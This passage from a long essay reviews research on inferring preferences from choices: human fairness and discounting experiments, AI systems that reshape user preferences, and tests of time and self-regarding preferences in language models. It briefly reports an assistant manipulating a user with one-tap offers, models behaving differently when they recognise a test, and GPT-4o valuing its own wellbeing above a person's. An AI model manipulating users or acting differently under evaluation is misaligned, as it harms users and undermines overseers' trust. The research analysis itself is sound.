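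In the second phase, participants accepted or rejected offers for another player, whom the researchers called the Teacher. These decisions did not affect the participants' pay. After each decision, participants saw what the Teacher would have preferred. Half of them had a Teacher who rejected only offers that left him with the smaller share. The others had a Teacher who also rejected offers that gave him the larger share. The third phase repeated the first, with participants again playing for themselves.

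At the start, participants often rejected offers that left them behind but seldom rejected offers that put them ahead. After the lessons, both groups rejected more of the offers that left them behind, but only the group whose Teacher disliked being ahead became more likely to reject offers that put them ahead. Their rejection rate rose by 10 percentage points more than the other group's for 70-cent offers and 15 points more for 90-cent offers. Their fairness ratings for these offers also fell by about one point more on a seven-point scale. Aversion to both kinds of inequality therefore seems to have transferred, including aversion to being ahead, which is expensive to act on.

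If a designer fixed the usual limits of the inequality formula in advance, the algorithm would have to treat all these rejections as errors. Accepting 90 cents when the proposer gets 10 is worth 90 − g × 80 to the responder, where g is how much she minds being ahead, so she refuses only if g is above 1.125. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that g is below 1, because anyone with a higher g would throw away money to reduce her own lead.

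The lessons also carried over to offers the Teacher had not commented on. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues withheld his views on the two most unequal splits. Participants who had learned only that he disliked receiving 70 cents still became more likely to refuse 90 cents for themselves, by 12 percentage points compared with the other group. During the lessons, a model in which people estimate how much the Teacher minds getting less than the other person, and how much he minds getting more, predicted participants' choices better than models in which people learn a separate response to each offer.

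These participants therefore learned something general enough to apply to a new case, unlike the father's habit, which is tied to one journey. But they may have learned what the Teacher wanted, or what the researchers seemed to approve of, without coming to want it themselves. Lower fairness ratings don't settle this, because the participants had also seen the Teacher's ratings.

Another weakness, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that no group had a neutral Teacher. People whose Teacher happily accepted 90 cents may have learned to accept such offers themselves, which would widen the gap between the groups. An earlier study by some of the same researchers included an indifferent Teacher and found that rejections changed little without teaching, but it covered only offers that gave people less than the other player.

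Training can also change one sign of concern for others without changing another. In *Learning to interpret one's own outcome as unjustified amplifies altruistic compensation*, trained participants spent an average of €5.29 on compensating someone who got less in an unequal division, compared with €4.33 in the control group. They spent about the same as the control group on punishing the person who got more (€5.89 compared with €6.10). An algorithm that measured concern for others only by willingness to punish would have missed the effect of the training.

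### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone who is new to an activity has no old habits, but her choices are still a poor record of her preferences, because she doesn't know them yet. Lawrence Chan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Anca Dragan studied this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). A multi-armed bandit is a problem, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from experience how rewarding each is. In the assistive version, an assistant sees which option the person picks and can substitute another. The person experiences the reward, but the assistant never observes it.

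A person who does better on her own isn't always easier to help, because the assistant can learn about the rewards only from her choices, and those choices may reveal less about what she has just experienced.

Suppose a woman enjoys tea 80% of the time and coffee 40% of the time, but doesn't know this. She orders the same drink again if she enjoyed it and switches if she didn't. In the long run she orders tea 75% of the time and enjoys 70% of her drinks. An assistant that knows this rule can tell from each order whether she enjoyed the previous drink. It soon learns that she enjoys tea more often, and if it then brings her tea every time, she enjoys 80% of her drinks.

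A more careful drinker might keep a running average for each drink and eventually settle on tea. She would do better this way if she had no help, but each order would reveal less about how much she liked the previous drink. An impatient drinker might try each drink once, happen to enjoy only the coffee, and order coffee from then on. An algorithm that assumed she already knew her own tastes would infer a strong preference for coffee and grow more confident with every cup. Evans and colleagues' algorithm could allow for false beliefs about which restaurants were open, but this drinker's false belief is about what she enjoys.

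The assistive bandit still makes the simplifying assumption that the rewards are fixed and the person only has to discover them. The assistant can speed up or hinder that discovery, for example by bringing tea so early that she never finds out whether she likes coffee, but it can't change which drink she would enjoy.

### AI systems that change the preferences they serve

Real systems may change what people want as well as what they know. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports that people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm in a dictator game were less willing to punish an unfair person afterwards. The experiments did not include a neutral or generous algorithm, so the effect may come from dealing with any machine. Either way, an algorithm that measured these people's fairness after the first game would have measured something another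 algorithm had changed.

Micah Carroll and co-authors modelled this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They treat the person's reward function as part of the situation the AI acts on, so an action can change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. The designer then has to choose whether to go by the person's judgement from before the change or after it.

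Suppose someone values a dollar next month at 95 cents today. She prefers $110 next month, which is worth $104.50 to her now, to $100 today. An assistant then fills her phone with one-tap offers, and after a few weeks she values next month's dollar at only 85 cents. The $110 is now worth $93.50 to her, so she takes the $100. She is glad to have the money, though before the offers began she would have wanted the assistant to leave her alone.

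One answer is to serve her earlier preferences. Kanwal and Tran explain in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that, according to Carroll and co-authors, inverse reinforcement learning does this implicitly because it learns from behaviour recorded before the AI acts. This approach would keep the assistant from sending the offers, but it would also hold her to her old preferences after she had changed them for good reasons. For example, a student who had come to love jazz would keep getting the pop music she used to listen to.

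Another answer is to serve her later preferences. RLHF tends to do this, because raters judge an answer after seeing it. In the example, she would approve of the $100 after weeks of offers, but she would equally have approved of the $110 if the assistant had left her alone, so the assistant can't tell from her approval that it has done anything wrong. It also has an incentive to make her easier to please.

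Recommendation systems that optimize for immediate engagement serve whatever a person wants at each moment, including wants the systems have just created. A designer can weaken the incentive to create such wants by making the AI plan only a short way ahead, so that it gains nothing from the preferences the person will have next month. The AI then performs worse on anything that needs planning, and it can still change the person's preferences by accident.

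The most cautious answer in Carroll and co-authors' paper requires the AI's behaviour to be at least as good as inaction by every preference the person might have. The one-tap offers fail this test, because by her earlier weight $100 is worse than the $104.50 she would have had. Getting her the $110 today would pass, since it is better than waiting by both weights. But inaction always passes too. Few useful actions are an improvement by every preference a person might come to have, and Kanwal and Tran expect that in real cases the rule would often recommend inaction.

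Kanwal and Tran think all these answers overlook that people partly form their preferences while choosing, so there may be no complete set of earlier preferences for an AI to find. They cite experiments in which people valued an option more after picking it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. People also rank the same options differently depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price them. If Kanwal and Tran are right, asking a person what she prefers can help create the preference she reports.

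They therefore model the state of the world, the person's beliefs and her preferences as changing together. The AI's actions and the way its designers present the options affect all three. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, but only within limits on how it may change her. One limit caps the total conflict over time between layers of her preferences, such as a short-term want and a long-term commitment. Another caps how much she would regret the whole course of events, judged by the standards she ends up with.

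The limit on regret wouldn't rule out the one-tap offers, because by the end she doesn't regret them. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which might rule them out. But somebody has to decide how much conflict or regret is tolerable and what counts as manipulation, and these decisions are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The proposal helps by making these assumptions easier to see and discuss, but it doesn't reduce the need for them.

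Some of the evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. In a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed, but people can post gloomier messages without wanting anything different. Kanwal and Tran count present bias as a change in preferences over time, but the hyperbolic discounter who plans to wait for $110 and then takes the $100 has the same discount curve throughout. An algorithm given her curve could have predicted the reversal a month ahead, but to predict the effect of the one-tap offers, it would also have needed information about how such offers change people.

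### Whether the direction of a preference survives

A defender of fixed constraints can reply that training changes the strength of a preference but not its direction. The one-tap offers lowered the weight on next month's money from 0.95 to 0.85, both below 1. In Treiman and colleagues' first two experiments, people accepted larger offers more often than smaller ones whether or not they were training an AI, and those training one responded more strongly to offer size. A designer who assumed only that people like more money for themselves would apparently have been right about every group.

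The reply is plausible for discounting. Zhang and colleagues mention research in which people pick up another person's willingness to wait, but someone can become more patient without preferring a reward because it comes later. None of the ultimatum or dictator experiments tested for such a preference, so the main evidence for the reply is that discounting is widespread among people with very different upbringings.

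The case for self-regard is weaker. Between $1 and $5, every extra dollar makes the participant richer and the split more equal, so someone who cared only about equality would also accept more of the larger offers. In Treiman and colleagues' experiments, only the step from $5 to $6 separates the two motives. Zhang and colleagues' offers separate them better, because moving from 50 cents to 90 makes the participant richer and the split less equal. After the lessons, some people became more likely to refuse the 90 cents. Someone who accepts 50 cents and refuses 90 has chosen to end up with less, which reverses the usual preference for more money, at least in this game. The average shift was modest, and most people may still prefer more money, but a fixed constraint could not represent those who had changed.

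Even a correct assumption about direction can mislead an algorithm if the behaviour is a habit. The earlier inference about someone who gives up a three-day holiday this summer for a four-day one next summer assumes that she compared the two. But she may always book a year ahead because a former employer required it. If so, her booking is no evidence of how much she values the extra day, even though she discounts the future like everyone else. To tell whether she was acting from habit, the algorithm would have to see whether she still booked a year ahead when next summer's holiday lasted only two days.

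## Tests of preferences in trained AI systems

It is hard to tell what a language model values from its choices because training produced them all, just as habit made it hard to tell what the father who kept driving past the nursery valued. Researchers have nonetheless given models the choices that economists give people, and some models answer much as people do. Taking $100 now over $110 later may look like human impatience, but whether that answer reveals an objective depends on why the model gave it.

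### Four explanations of one answer

The model might take the $100 because it prefers earlier money, meaning that it would also act to get money sooner in other situations. It might be imitating human text, in which people often take the money now. Its developers might have rewarded similar answers in training, perhaps because raters liked short, decisive advice. Or it might be guessing that the tester wants a typically human answer, since the question looks like an experiment on impatience.

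Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the conditions. If the model is imitating text, its base model (trained only to predict text) should already favour the $100, and the answer should change with the kind of person who seems to be writing. If reward in training is responsible, the tendency should appear only after post-training. If the model is guessing what the tester hopes to find, hints about this should change its answer even if the options don't change. A preference should persist through these changes in wording. It should also affect what the model does when nobody is asking about it, for instance by making the model work better when good work brings the money sooner.

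A model's answer could come from imitation, reward or both, and either could leave the model with a real preference, just as upbringing can leave a person with one. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can therefore show where an answer came from, but not whether it reflects an aim. To learn whether it does, researchers have to see how far the tendency extends beyond the question asked. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which complicates all these comparisons.

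Language models also have no obvious use for money, so a model that turns down $110 loses nothing it could have spent. The payments in Ruggeri and colleagues' survey were hypothetical too, but the participants knew what they would do with $500.

### Choices between money now and money later

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the best-known evidence that models discount later money as people do. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now, and used it to calculate the weight the model gave to later money. A hyperbola fitted the weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbola also fitted more capable models better than less capable ones, although this comparison leaves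 out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone doesn't establish this. If a hyperbola and an exponential curve both halve the value of money after one year, money received after five years has a weight of 0.17 under the hyperbola and 0.03 under the exponential curve. But under a hyperbola that halves the value after one month, the weight after five years is 0.016. To know how patient GPT-4o's answers are, we also need the value of k, which determines how quickly the curve falls.

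GPT-4o's answers were much less orderly in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small payments, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first question where the model would switch to the later payment. GPT-4o gave scattered answers to the same list, and it tended to apply high discount rates even when told to be future-oriented. The format may be partly responsible, because the model had to make eight comparisons and report a single number. If so, the smooth hyperbola describes how GPT-4o answers one kind of question and may not apply to another.

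Mazyaki and colleagues also measured how much instructions changed each model's patience. They could infer discount factors only between 0.62 and 0.95, so the largest possible gap between a model told to be present-oriented and the same model told to be future-oriented was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that gap. Both also became more patient in the role of a "finance minister" and less patient in an imagined disaster.

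This flexibility makes the models' default answers harder to interpret, though it doesn't rule out a preference, since a person can also answer as a finance minister would. When told to act as an AI, both models chose patiently, and Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that they had internalised a future orientation. But the instruction made "AI" a role, so the models may only have given the answers they associated with that role. Grok-3 gave the same answer under every description, which could reflect either a firm preference or a stock reply.

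Some models don't even discount in the right direction. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families to choose between payments at delays of up to 180 days. They then fitted the formula

probability of choosing the later payment = σ(b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium),

where the premium is the proportion by which the later payment exceeds the earlier one, and σ, the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula, turns the total into a probability. Someone who discounts has a negative b₁ and a positive b₂. With b₀ at 0, b₁ at −0.02 per day and b₂ at 4, for example, she needs a premium of 15% to wait 30 days and 30% to wait 60.

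For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the premium required for waiting fell as the delay grew. Most of the other fitted surfaces also lacked the expected shape. The clearest exception was the larger Qwen3-8B, whose required premium rose with the delay, but its indifference points depended on whether it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The direction of discounting is the safest thing for a designer to hold fixed in people, but even that assumption would often fail for these models.

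*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result, using a standard 27-item questionnaire and a later version of Qwen3-4B. The models' discount parameter k was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. This means that $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 today to the models and about $72 to the average person. So the models did appear to discount, but three to eight times less steeply than people. Reasoning aloud made the 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased and the 8-billion-parameter model unusually patient.

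The same researchers then tested whether this patience guided sensible decisions. In 960 investment questions, Qwen3-4B chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some questions set a deadline for results one to five years away, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The model picked the ten-year payment in 47% to 53% of these cases. Its choice depended mainly on which option was listed first, so the near-even split did not come from weighing the options and finding them close. Raising the later payment from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

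Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 29 other models, and only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, respected the deadline 95% to 100% of the time. But the smaller Claude models did so by using a simple either-or rule that failed at longer deadlines, so a model could score high without understanding the trade-off well.

### Changing a model's patience from the inside

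Researchers can also look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. If changing them in a particular way makes a model more patient, the model's choices must depend on something those numbers represent.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried to steer the time preferences of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They collected 400 questions, each with a short-term answer and a long-term one. One pair contrasted what a team could deliver in 30 days with the position it wanted in ten years. They averaged the model's activations over the long-term answers and subtracted the average for the short-term answers to get a direction in activation space. Adding this direction to the activations while the model is answering should push it towards the long term, and subtracting it should do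 the reverse.

They tested the effect on questions about money, which they had not used to find the direction. In each question, a user could take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years, and asked the model which to choose. On average, the unaltered model switched to the later payment when it was 2.67 times the earlier one. With the strongest push towards the short term, the later payment had to be 8.34 times as large, and with the strongest push towards the long term, only 1.12 times. Adding a random direction of the same size had smaller effects with no consistent sign, so the changes did not come merely from disturbing the model.

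This is good evidence that the direction influences the model's advice about time. It is weaker evidence about the model's own preferences, because the user asked what she should do, and a model can recommend waiting without having a preference of its own. Mráz and Shenk also warn that their direction may not isolate time. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more urgent and practical, so the direction may also reflect some of those differences.

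The strongest additions were also large, up to about two thirds of the usual size of the activations. Steering can create a tendency that the unaltered model doesn't have, just as a drug can make a cautious person reckless. Its effects show that the activations influence the model's behavior, but not how the model behaves without steering.

One result suggests an influence beyond questions about preference. When the model planned trips, a moderate push towards the long term raised the share of commonsense checks that its itineraries passed, while a push towards the short term lowered it. A very strong push towards the long term also made the plans worse, probably because the text became less coherent. The better planning could equally come from greater concern for later consequences or from the more systematic style of the long-term answers.

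In the smaller Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that activations represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. A simple classifier using these activations distinguished short-term from long-term text best at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy. Steering worked best earlier, at layers 19 to 22, where it raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4, enough to turn even odds into a 77% chance.

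This model, which ignored deadlines about half the time, had a detailed internal representation of how far away ten years is, but that representation had little effect on which payment it chose. Researchers who find a concept of time inside a model still have to show that the model uses it to make decisions, and which ones.

### Utility functions from forced choices

Most of *Utility Engineering* covers a much wider range of preferences than those about time. Mazeika and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked a model each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

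To turn these answers into a utility function, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which represents how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a score on the normal distribution into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and checked whether they predicted the rest.

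The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z, but z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples of options, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

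The consistency is real, but another of their results makes it less informative. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A single model can therefore produce very different rankings on request. Its default ranking may belong to the helpful assistant character it was trained to play. That character still matters in practice because users interact with it.

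The models' utilities also became more similar to one another as model size increased. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models learned from much of the same text, which would favour the imitation explanation. But these were chat models, which had also received further training, and similarities in that training across companies could have had the same effect.

Changing the ranking took little training. The researchers simulated an assembly of American citizens and trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the assembly's votes. On new questions, the model's agreement with the majority rose from 73% to 91%. Yet when it answered open questions, it named its highest-utility option only 30% of the time, compared with 37% before. The training clearly changed how the model answered A-or-B questions, but it is harder to tell whether it changed what the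 model would try to bring about.

Critics have concentrated on the forced choice. When models had no clear preference, they often chose by position, with GPT-4o favouring A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favouring B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, citing as evidence that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the model had failed to compare the options, because it removes a bias unrelated to the outcomes. In one such case, Tak and colleagues found that an Olmo 3 model that seemed indifferent to whether a gamble's odds were known was largely following the order of the options.

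Changes of wording had less effect. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed similar across seven languages, different spellings and labels, and long stretches of unrelated computer code. But every version still required the model to pick one option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested that requirement with the countries whose citizens' lives GPT-4o had appeared to value unequally. It compared every pair of countries in both orders, with and without a neutral option. When the model had no neutral option, a ranking appeared, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. The paper presents this as a limit on what such questions can reveal, because forcing a choice can make a slight leaning look like a considered judgement.

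A neutral answer would also be ambiguous, because developers train models not to rank nationalities. A model could choose "neutral" because of that training and still favour one country elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues observe that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly.

A model can also rank options consistently but give inconsistent estimates of how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates departed from this rule too much for a single utility function to summarise them faithfully. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict *Utility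 Engineering*, but they are a reason for caution when using a model to estimate how much better one outcome is than another.

### Self-regard in language models

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. They call this a degree of selfishness. In the simple formula for self-regard, the first preference would correspond to a w below 1 for the American.

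To compare goods, the researchers fitted U = a × ln(N) + b for each person or group, where N is the amount of a good, such as years of healthy life, and then found amounts with equal utility. If two goods have the same a, one unit of the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) units of the second. A difference of 2.3 between b₁ and b₂ gives an exchange rate of about ten to one when a is 1, but a difference of only 0.23 gives the same rate when a is 0.1. A model whose utilities depend little on quantity can therefore seem to make extreme trade-offs when it only slightly favours one side. This may help explain why GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

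It's also unclear what a year of healthy life would be for GPT-4o. People have written many stories about machines that want to survive, and a model may draw on them when asked to compare its wellbeing with a person's. Reward in training seems a less likely cause of answers that put the model first, since developers have little reason to encourage them.

A dictator game would be a more direct test, especially if a base model and its post-trained version both played it. Suppose the base model gave away 28% of the money, the human average, and the post-trained version gave away half. The first figure would suggest that the base model was imitating people, and the increase would have to come from post-training. Neither figure would measure w, however, because the game reveals a person's concern for others only if she wants to keep the money, and a model loses nothing by giving away half of an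 imaginary $100.

The prices that models give for ordinary objects can be far from self-interested. People usually ask more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. Tak and colleagues found the opposite in every model they tested. On average, Qwen3-4B would sell items such as mugs and notebooks for $5.17 but pay $7.89 to buy them. A trader could repeatedly buy such an item from the model and sell it back, making an average profit of $2.72 each time.

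Tak and colleagues tested whether the model assumed that a seller wants to get rid of things. They told it that the item was a gift and that someone else had asked to buy it, but the model still priced it at only $4.13. They suggest that helpfulness training may have taught models to name fair prices instead of pursuing their own interests. This is plausible but untested, and asking a base model for the same prices would be the obvious comparison. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B gave away more in a dictator game when the researchers steered it towards sadness, so any single measure of its generosity would also depend on the emotional tone of the prompt.

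Researchers could check whether a model's self-regard is the same in different settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a method that gives models 15 standard sets of choices, including tests of social preferences, and compares the preferences inferred from those choices with those inferred from strategic games. If the two estimates agreed, a stable preference would be more likely. For the choice tasks, the method assumes Boltzmann rationality plus occasional completely random answers. A habit of picking the first option isn't random, so researchers would have to balance the order of the options to keep the habit from looking like a preference.

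### Whether preferred outcomes change how a model works

The most direct way to test whether a model's stated preferences are aims is to see whether it will work to satisfy them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first had each model choose between outcomes involving policies, the lives of people of different nationalities or religions, or the lives of animals of different species. A utility function fitted to some of these choices predicted the rest with 94.4% accuracy, so the models ranked outcomes as consistently as those in *Utility Engineering*.

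The models then completed four kinds of writing task: essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which.

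The models' work for outcomes they ranked highly won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. If the models had wanted those outcomes, their work for them should have been better.

The models could have done better work. When the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, their work won 76.8% of comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, and that work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated consequence. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so a response learned in training affected the quality of the work even though each model's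 own ranking did not.

This counts against treating the rankings as goals, though it isn't decisive. A person may care which charity receives a donation and still write the same essay for either, particularly if she doubts that the sponsor exists. The judges might also have missed small differences. The experiment didn't test money at different times or the model's own wellbeing, so it doesn't show whether those could motivate a model.

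A model's preferences can affect users even when they don't affect its effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and co-authors in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused. A model that favours early rewards could likewise give impatient financial advice, even if it has no use for money itself.

### Inferring an objective from human-like choices

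When a model's choices match a human regularity, this is weak evidence that the model has a preference, because other explanations, such as imitation, predict the same choices. Suppose a model with a real preference for early money would take the early $100 90% of the time, and a model that only imitated people would take it 80% of the time. Seeing a model take the $100 multiplies the odds of a real preference over imitation by only 9/8. Repeating the question adds little evidence if the model has a stock answer. A test for which the explanations predict different results, such as whether the model works harder for earlier money, could change the odds much more.

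Agreement with human discounting patterns is more useful for predicting a model's answers than for inferring its objectives. If GPT-4o's choices between sooner and later payments follow a hyperbolic discount curve, then whatever the cause, and even if the model has no objective, a developer can estimate its answer for a new sum and delay in the same format. The developer can also check whether its advice would lead users to give up too much later income.

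An algorithm that inferred an objective from such choices would depend on its behavioural model, as it does with people. Suppose it assumed Boltzmann rationality and observed Qwen3-4B's answers to the investment questions only when the ten-year payment was in the position that Qwen3-4B favours. It would infer that Qwen3-4B was extremely patient, or extremely impatient if the positions were reversed. If the positions were balanced, it would infer indifference between $20,000 that arrives before the deadline and $500,000 that arrives years after it.

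A designer could add a term for position, just as one could add a habit term for the father. But language models have tendencies that no one would predict from studying people, such as selling a mug for less than they would pay for it. Assumptions about human error would therefore leave out many of the errors that matter. The designer would have to test even the direction of discounting separately in each model, and again after further training.

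## Arguments over whether AI should adopt self-regard and discounting

Since a person's choices can't show whether her impatience and self-regard are biases or values, the designer has to decide on ethical grounds whether an AI should adopt them. Many researchers skip this decision. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known papers on human preference data, so it probably leans towards preferences. An AI that simply satisfies preferences takes on people's impatience and self-regard, even if no one has argued that it should.

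Over short periods, impatience mostly costs a person her own later comfort, while self-regard costs other people something. The two therefore need separate arguments.

### Hume on the near and the remote

In *Of the origin of government*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume argued that people respond more to how vividly they imagine something than to how good it is. Whatever is close in space or time strikes the imagination more strongly, so people choose it even when they are convinced that something more distant is better. In his view, people break rules that they know serve their interests because the gain from an act such as cheating a neighbour is immediate, while the damage to society seems far away.

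When Hume thinks about a choice a year ahead, he always resolves to take the greater good, whether it will come sooner or later. As the moment approaches, he feels drawn to the nearer good and struggles to keep his resolution. He regrets this weakness and tries to overcome it through reflection, advice from friends and repeated resolutions. When these fail, he welcomes anything that will restrain him. The hyperbolic discounter who plans to wait for $110 and then takes the $100 follows the same pattern.

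Hume's remedy is government. Because people can't change their nature, they change their situation by giving a few magistrates and ministers an immediate interest in enforcing the rules. He considers the objection that people who can't prefer a remote good would never agree to this. He answers that they agree in advance, while the temptation is still distant. An AI assistant could do something similar for one person, such as moving part of her pay into savings before she can spend it. A designer who accepted Hume's account would treat her impatience as a bias, because she regrets it herself.

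Considering two options well in advance eliminates impatience only when the options are close together in time. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.03 per year, a benefit in one year has a weight of 0.97 and a benefit in 101 years has a weight of 0.25. Someone who discounts this way can plan sensibly for next year and still give little weight to benefits a century later.

### The case against pure time preference

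Exponential discounters keep to their plans, so Hume's argument from regret doesn't apply to them. The case against their impatience has to be that delay alone is no reason to care less about an outcome. Economists call discounting for delay alone pure time preference, to distinguish it from discounting for risk or future wealth. Ramsey (1928), a philosopher and mathematician writing about how much a nation should save, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and, like Hume, blamed it on a weak imagination. Later in the same article, he still worked out what would follow from it.

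Derek Parfit developed the objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared distance in time with distance in space. Few people think a death matters less because it happens a thousand miles away, and a death in a hundred years is just as bad for the person who dies. Parfit accepted that later effects are often less certain or fall on richer people, but he thought a decision-maker should account for these facts directly, because uncertainty and wealth don't grow by a fixed percentage each year.

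Ramsey himself expressed a different view in private. *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Dasgupta, 2023) quotes a 1925 talk in which he told a Cambridge discussion society that he saw time in perspective. He said that the world would cool and everything would die, but that at compound interest the present value of this was almost nothing. Ramsey may have changed his mind before he wrote the article, but Dasgupta prefers the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and the right rate for society in the article. On that reading, an AI could reasonably use a woman's own discount rate when it spends her money on her, and a much lower rate when its decisions affect people who aren't born yet.

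### One life now or many in 200 years

The choice of discount curve makes little difference over a few years but an enormous one over centuries. At 3% a year, exponential discounting weights a benefit t years away by 1/1.03^t. Hyperbolic discounting with a k of 0.03 weights it by 1/(1 + 0.03t), so the two weights are equal at one year.

| Delay | Exponential, 3% a year | Hyperbolic, k = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
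| 1 year | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 years | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 100 years | 0.052 | 0.25 |
| 200 years | 0.0027 | 0.14 |

An AI might advise a government on storing nuclear waste. A cheaper store would free enough money to save one life now, but it would leak in 200 years. With the exponential weights, the AI would recommend the cheaper store even if the leak killed 369 people. With the hyperbolic weights, it would do so only if the leak killed six or fewer. Without discounting, it would reject the cheaper store if the leak killed two or more.

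People's everyday choices provide very little evidence about which of these answers they would accept. After ten years the two weights still differ by only about 3%, so an algorithm that learned from decisions about holidays and savings would have to extrapolate far beyond its data.

Hyperbolic weights favour the distant future more than exponential ones do, but they also produce reversals between generations. Suppose a fund could help one million people in 100 years or three million in 200 years. If today's hyperbolic weights are 0.25 at 100 years and about 0.14 at 200 years, waiting 200 years is better, because helping the three million is worth about 0.43 and helping the one million is worth 0.25. After 100 years, the same curve gives a weight of 1 to people alive then and 0.25 to people a century later. Helping one million immediately now beats helping three million later, by 1 to 0.75,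 so the managers spend the fund. The managers haven't broken a resolution of their own, since other people made the original plan. An AI that managed the fund throughout would have to choose which generation's weights to use.

### Uncertainty, wealth and people's own choices

Ramsey's objection is compatible with discounting for risk. If humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the chance that anyone will be alive in 200 years to benefit from a safer waste store is 82%. At 1% a year, the chance is 13%. But to justify a 3% discount rate from this risk alone, someone would have to believe that humanity had only about a 5% chance of surviving the next century.

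However, an AI that adopts a person's discounting may count risk twice. A woman might give a payment due next year a weight of 0.95 only because she thinks there is a 5% chance it will never arrive. An AI that estimated the same risk and also adopted her weight would value the payment at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

Greater wealth is another reason to discount money, because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Economists use the formula

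discount rate on money = δ + η × g,

where δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If g is 2% and η is 1.5, the rate is 3% even when δ is zero. An AI could therefore discount future money at 3% and still count everyone's wellbeing equally, whenever they live. The formula gives it no reason to discount the deaths from the leak, because dying is no less bad for someone who is rich.

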